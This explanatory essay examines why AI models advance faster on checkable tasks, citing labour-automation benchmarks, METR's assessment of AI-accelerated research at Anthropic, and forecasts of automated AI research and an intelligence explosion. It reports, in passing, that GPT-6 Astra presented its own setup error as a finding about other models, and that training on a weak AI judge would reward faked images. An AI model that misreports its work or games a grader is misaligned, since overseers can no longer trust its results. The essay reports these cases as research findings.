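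Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, thinks a task is easier to automate if a program can check the result. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* uses this idea to explain why models have improved so much more at programming than at writing or consulting.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel told the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson that for a model to learn a task, it has to be able to repeat the task as well as have its results checked. It is easy to check whether somebody has bought the right item on Amazon, but a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same checkout, because the site will detect and block them. Patel suggests that this is why models have been slow to learn to use computers. Developers can build imitation websites for models to practise on, but doing this for every site takes a lot of work.

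In programming, a developer can copy a project into hundreds of containers and have the model attempt the same feature in each. Every attempt starts from the same place, so if one succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what the model did. But a trader can't repeat the same day in the market, and an entrepreneur can't launch the same business a hundred times. If one launch succeeds and another fails a year later, a change in the economy may be the reason.

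Patel notes that models need so many parallel attempts because nobody has solved sample efficiency. A system that could learn from three launches, as some entrepreneurs do, wouldn't need an environment it could reset.

Feedback can also be slow. Patel described how Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get models to write good flashcards, using reinforcement learning, long prompts and other methods. It didn't work well. Patel thinks the main difficulty is that the writer has to imagine what a reader will be thinking when the card comes up for review in three months. A developer who wanted real feedback on each card would have to wait that long.

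Having another model judge the work can speed up feedback. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had trained one model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language and another to check the checker, and that this seemed to work. The approach has worked less well for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an AI judge, tuned it to match human evaluators' overall pass rate for four earlier systems, and then tried it on two newer models.

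| Model | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the overestimates to the judge's difficulty using professional software. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file will miss this. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for faking pictures.

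Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers from research carried out by AI agents. They also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. If so, even a model that learned as quickly as a person would take a long time to transform most workplaces.

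### How much real work do models complete?

The Remote Labor Index measures open-ended work directly, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and just under $600 each on average. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

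At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. This was still the top score on 7 September (Yanakiev, 2026), and developers have since released stronger models. So the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe hasn't prevented rapid progress on open-ended work, although models still fail at most of it.

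A success rate of 15.8% also limits the savings from automation. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average professional's fee, even before paying someone to check the results.

The models' success didn't depend on how long a project took a person. They failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but in minutes they finished some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. Success may have depended mainly on which skills developers had trained, though the benchmark doesn't test that.

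Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to automate its own work by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marking the results by the same standards (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back, if a person had submitted it.

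Two of the failures are relevant to learning. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still made a cluttered chart that didn't fit their style. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples as one of the things the models did worse. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported its own setup mistake as a finding about the models.

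Newer models haven't passed either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. However, Epoch had already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models master them tends to make the models look less capable than they are.

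Models score higher on some other tests of office work. The table gives the best result for each.

| Test | Work | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's regular work | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% of requirements |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |

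The APEX-Agents score comes from *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, which also sells expert data to AI developers. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness. But the tasks in all three are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

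Reliability is another problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An employer who can't tell which answers are wrong still needs somebody to check them.

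The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

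METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

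The length of tasks that models can complete may be growing more slowly in real workplaces. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

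Field trials with programmers suggest that local knowledge matters, though they used models that are now old. Trials of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, included nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, and newer employees gained the most. In an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. One likely reason is that the developers had a lot of knowledge about their projects that the models lacked. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the results unreliable.

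### Tasks, whole jobs and new work

Automating most of today's office tasks probably doesn't require human-level sample efficiency. Many of these tasks are common enough to justify enormous training costs, and developers can pool examples of the less common ones. They still have to find good ways to score the work, and in November 2026, Patel said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. Patel estimates that IT makes up 1% of the economy and that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of IT. But if Douglas and Bricken are right, automating the rest mainly requires collecting data.

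Automating a whole job is harder, because even a few tasks that the model can't do will keep a person involved. Mollick's definition of human-level AI covers what people can do with a computer, and excludes most actual jobs because using a computer is only one part of them. If a job involves ten tasks a day and a model has a 95% chance of handling each one, its chance of getting through 20 working days without help is less than 1 in 25,000.

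A firm can get around this by reorganizing the work. The model in this example needs help about once every two days, so one person who can handle ten problems a day could support twenty models. That would remove up to 95% of the human labour without fully automating the job. Many of the remaining problems will be local or changing, so removing the last person requires a model that learns from a few examples or a short explanation. How quickly it must learn depends on the job. A payroll clerk's work changes when tax rules do, while a manager may face a new problem every day.

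Automating every cognitive task, including tasks that don't exist yet, requires fast learning if the model is to keep up with people. Nobody can collect examples of a new kind of work before it begins. A model that learns slowly might master each new task eventually, but people would do the work in the meantime, and some tasks would disappear before the model was ready. Simulation can help when someone knows the rules well enough to write them down, but people seldom know the rules of a new business or a new field of research that well.

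This kind of automation requires a model that can learn a new skill from about as much experience as a person would need, whether it learns through its weights, its notes or its prompt. Even so, the model doesn't have to learn from scratch on as little language as a child hears, because developers can spread the cost of pre-training over every later use, however many trillions of tokens it takes.

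## Could AI systems find the missing method themselves?

Current models learn slowly, but if they become good enough at AI research, they could find the learning method that human researchers haven't found. Developers could then use it to build a model that picks up a new job as quickly as a person does. On this plan, it doesn't matter much if current models are poor at other jobs, as GPT-6 is at video editing.

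The argument that AI systems could find the missing method has three steps, each with less evidence than the one before. It starts from the fact that a program can measure some results of AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It then assumes that models will become excellent at such research, as they have at other work with measurable results. Finally, it assumes that large numbers of excellent automated researchers would discover a more sample-efficient learner, and not just a cheaper version of current ones.

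### Patel's change of mind

In June 2026, Patel was still offering to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028. Around then, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

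Patel's opinion of current models has changed much less. He describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence, as GPT-3 was, but far better at basically everything. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models. He thinks that would produce AI as generally capable as a person within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Patel's main precedent is mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes much of this to the models' persistence and their ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI research rewards the same abilities. Before the 2017 transformer paper, many researchers had noticed that attention could carry information across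 long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Patel thinks AI research may even suit models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand something, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas a company that wants a better training method mostly cares whether it works.

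One objection is that better data has improved pre-training more than better recipes have. Patel replies that improving the data is mostly work that machine learning researchers do without expertise in any other subject. That is a fair answer for pre-training, but it doesn't cover the worked examples that developers buy from lawyers and consultants, who know things that no AI researcher, human or automated, knows. For those skills, the plan depends on the automated researchers finding a method that needs far fewer examples.

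### How much has AI already sped up research?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The assessors saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computation, and staff surveys, and did about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

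They estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they think the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They are confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change, and think that most of the current acceleration probably comes from using AI in research.

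The companies' own figures are more dramatic. The first row below is METR's estimate. The self-reports come from METR's interviews and informal polls, described in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Patel reports the other two figures.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Benchmark progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
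| Productivity of Anthropic staff with its best internal model, by their own estimate | About 12 times what it would be without AI |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, over 26% in August |
| Daily use of coding agents by OpenAI's heaviest-using 10% of researchers | About $1,000 in early summer, over $7,000 by the end of August |

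Only the top row measures progress in the models. OpenAI's figure measures spending on agents, and a researcher can spend seven times as much without learning seven times as much. Anthropic says its code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The twelvefold self-report could be accurate and still fit a doubling in pace. Suppose AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The overall speed-up is

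$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

which equals 2 when $f$ is about 0.55. The unassisted work would then take up 91% of everyone's time, so making AI faster still at its share would add little. But the staff may also be wrong about their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in the spring, it gave a similar survey little weight because of its sample size, its framing and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

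Models also still work mostly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

None of this shows that the extra speed has helped models learn better from less data. A company can raise its benchmark scores by building practice environments faster, even if the resulting model needs as many examples as before. METR had access to Anthropic's records on data efficiency, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

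There is one small public example of automated research on sample efficiency, the BabyLM entry described earlier. It led its division in September but still learned far less from its text than a child does.

### Choosing the next experiment

A good researcher learns more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal* on eight new AI research problems, such as selecting pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. They recruited 24 experts, many from leading companies and universities, and had at least two of them attempt each problem. They then compared AI models with the best human attempt on each problem.

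If a model and an expert end with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower final score and calculate

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert used}}{\text{GPU hours the model used}}$$

The multiplier compares the chip time the better performer took to first reach the other's score with the other's full budget. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. This is much like action efficiency in a game, but it measures chip time instead of moves. Like the ARC-AGI-3 score, it excludes the time the model spends thinking.

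Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The study isolated the choice of experiments by keeping much else fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem and the scoring rule. Another model, Opus 4.8, wrote all the code for both human and model participants. Each participant had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing time over at most five days. The model under test only had to decide what to try next and what to conclude from the result.

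Jaffe and Sherburn removed one of these supports on four of the problems by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data, so the models had to work out for themselves how to tell whether they were improving. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen the rule. But someone looking for a new way of learning will often have to work without a scoring rule or validation data.

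Final scores also show slower progress than the multiplier, because models' speed at reaching a given result has improved much faster than the quality of their finished results. Measured by that quality, regardless of time taken, their performance relative to the experts has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a Claude model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined published techniques, some changed a technique, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found nothing new either. The experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either. Forty hours on one chip is a poor setting for inventing things, so the result doesn't show whether models or people would do better with more time.

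A more specific weakness in the transcripts was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a training run. The best human researchers first repeated the same run to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this step could cause problems in research on sample efficiency, where promising results can disappear when checked more carefully, as the benefit of pre-training on artificial patterns did.

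### Can small experiments find a better learner?

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations in forty hours. OpenAI used about 5,000 times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. Automated researchers can generate experiments faster than any company can run them at full size, so they have to test most ideas on small models.

A better learner could look worse at that size. Suppose that on a billion tokens a new method leaves three times as much avoidable error as the usual one, but that its error shrinks with the data to the power 0.5, instead of the 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. It catches up when the amount of data has grown by a factor of

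$$3^{1/(0.5-0.366)} \approx 3{,}600$$

or at 3.6 trillion tokens. If model size grows in step with the data, the run at which the new method draws level takes about 13 million times as much computation as the first test.

A careful researcher could still notice that the new method was catching up. At ten billion tokens, its disadvantage would have shrunk from 3 times to 2.2, and anyone who plotted the two curves could estimate where they would cross. Automated researchers could make such plots for thousands of ideas. But the real curves may bend, and a trend over one tenfold increase is weak evidence of what would happen over three more.

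Sample efficiency is also easier to test than most research goals, because the aim is to do well with little data. A method that could learn from 100 million words as a child does would beat every BabyLM entry, and showing this wouldn't take trillions of tokens. The method might need a lot of computation for each word, as many current methods do, but a company could afford that at this scale. Testing whether a model keeps improving at a job is harder to speed up. If the client takes a week to comment on each video, fifty projects take about a year.

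Training the AI researcher is another problem, because that training would itself be sample-inefficient. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run described earlier used 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt were a 40-hour experiment at $2.50 an hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use, chip time alone would cost $530 million. A leading company could afford that, but the delay would be a bigger problem. The run updated the model 10,400 times, so if each update had to wait 40 hours for results, training would take 47 years.

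Developers can avoid this with shorter experiments and fewer updates, or by relying on skills that carry over from mathematics and programming. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments well. If that is right, the progress since December 2025 was a by-product of general improvement, and direct training might speed it up.

Models can also replace some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave several models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and had them predict the scores. The baseline was to guess that each score would equal the last one. Because repeated runs vary, even the best possible prediction would have some error. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline and that best prediction, and at the current rate they would close 90% of it by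 October 2030. A researcher who can predict that an experiment will fail doesn't have to run it, but nobody can predict the results of the ideas that matter most here.

### Solving problems and choosing them

So far the automated researcher has been given a problem to work on. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that deciding which questions to ask is often at least half the work. The mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but took them in no particular order, would not reach an interesting one before the stars burnt out. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

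Ord thinks the greatest advances came from new fields, such as probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces. Someone could have explained the main ideas of the new geometries to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can create new fields like these. There is no good test of whether a question is worth asking, so there is no good reward for training a model to ask worthwhile questions.

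Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. The main question about sample efficiency has already been posed. A developer can ask a model to achieve the lowest possible error from a fixed 100 million words and let it work out how. The history of Atari programs also supports Patel, since their sample efficiency improved through a series of fairly ordinary steps.

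But the fixed target may be wrong, because a model can predict text well without being able to use the information in it. Someone has to notice this and design a target that measures the missing ability. This is close to Cindy Wu's objection about metrics. If people do this part, the research is only partly automated and moves at their pace.

The direct evidence on how well AI systems choose research projects is less impressive than the results on choosing experiments. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers matched the test's answers 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, Claude's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may themselves overlook the best idea.

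### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Even if automated researchers make progress, it may be slow. How fast they would progress was the main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published on 27 November. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving models that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

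Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of those who predicted a GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning, doubts that software improvements alone could deliver something like ten years of AI progress in six months. In that scenario, the amount of computation stays fixed and the amount of real data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats.

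Simple arithmetic shows what such a loop requires. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, and each further doubling needs $k$ times as much research as the last. Suppose also that every doubling multiplies the useful research effort by $g$, because the AI researchers have become better or more numerous. Each doubling then takes $k/g$ times as long as the one before. If $k$ is 1.6 and $g$ is 2, the times shrink by a fifth each round, and the total for any number of doublings stays below

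$$\frac{1}{1 - 1.6/2} = 5 \text{ years.}$$

Now suppose the researchers have to share a fixed set of chips for their experiments, so $g$ is only 1.4. Each doubling then takes 14% longer than the last. A modest change in how much research depends on experiments is therefore enough to turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled fits either case, because both allow an initial burst of progress when AI first becomes useful. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no serious bottleneck in computation or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the result.

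TasteVal supports Kokotajlo's side more. A researcher who needs less than half as much chip time for the same result effectively has more chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate for experimental taste into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the chance that better taste alone would set off a runaway loop rose from 51% to 88%. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this extrapolation naive because it assumes that skill grows as fast in research with huge clusters as it does on one chip with a clean score.

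Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues the opposite, that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line. As developers add agents and computation to a problem, more of the work is wasted or repeated. That would lower $g$ in the calculation above, even for a company with plenty of chips.

Several people have made numerical forecasts of the outcome. The table adds forecasts by Anthropic co-founder Clark, from *Automating AI Research* (2026), and by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, from *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

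| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |

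Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely, but their expectations for a typical future are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo's claim about data inefficiency requires more than fast research, because automated researchers must also be able to recognize the right method when they try it. If the missing ingredient is a better learning rule, small experiments might reveal it within months of research being automated. If it is a set of innate rewards like those Marblestone proposes, automated researchers could try many sets in simulation, provided the simulated world is rich enough for the right ones to matter. A method whose value appears only after a model has spent a year in a real job would take at least a year to test, however many researchers there were.

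Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The games could be an excellent test of sample efficiency, since Steam sells thousands of them and many take a person dozens of hours to finish. Whether a win was evidence of human-level sample efficiency would depend on how long the AI had practised first.
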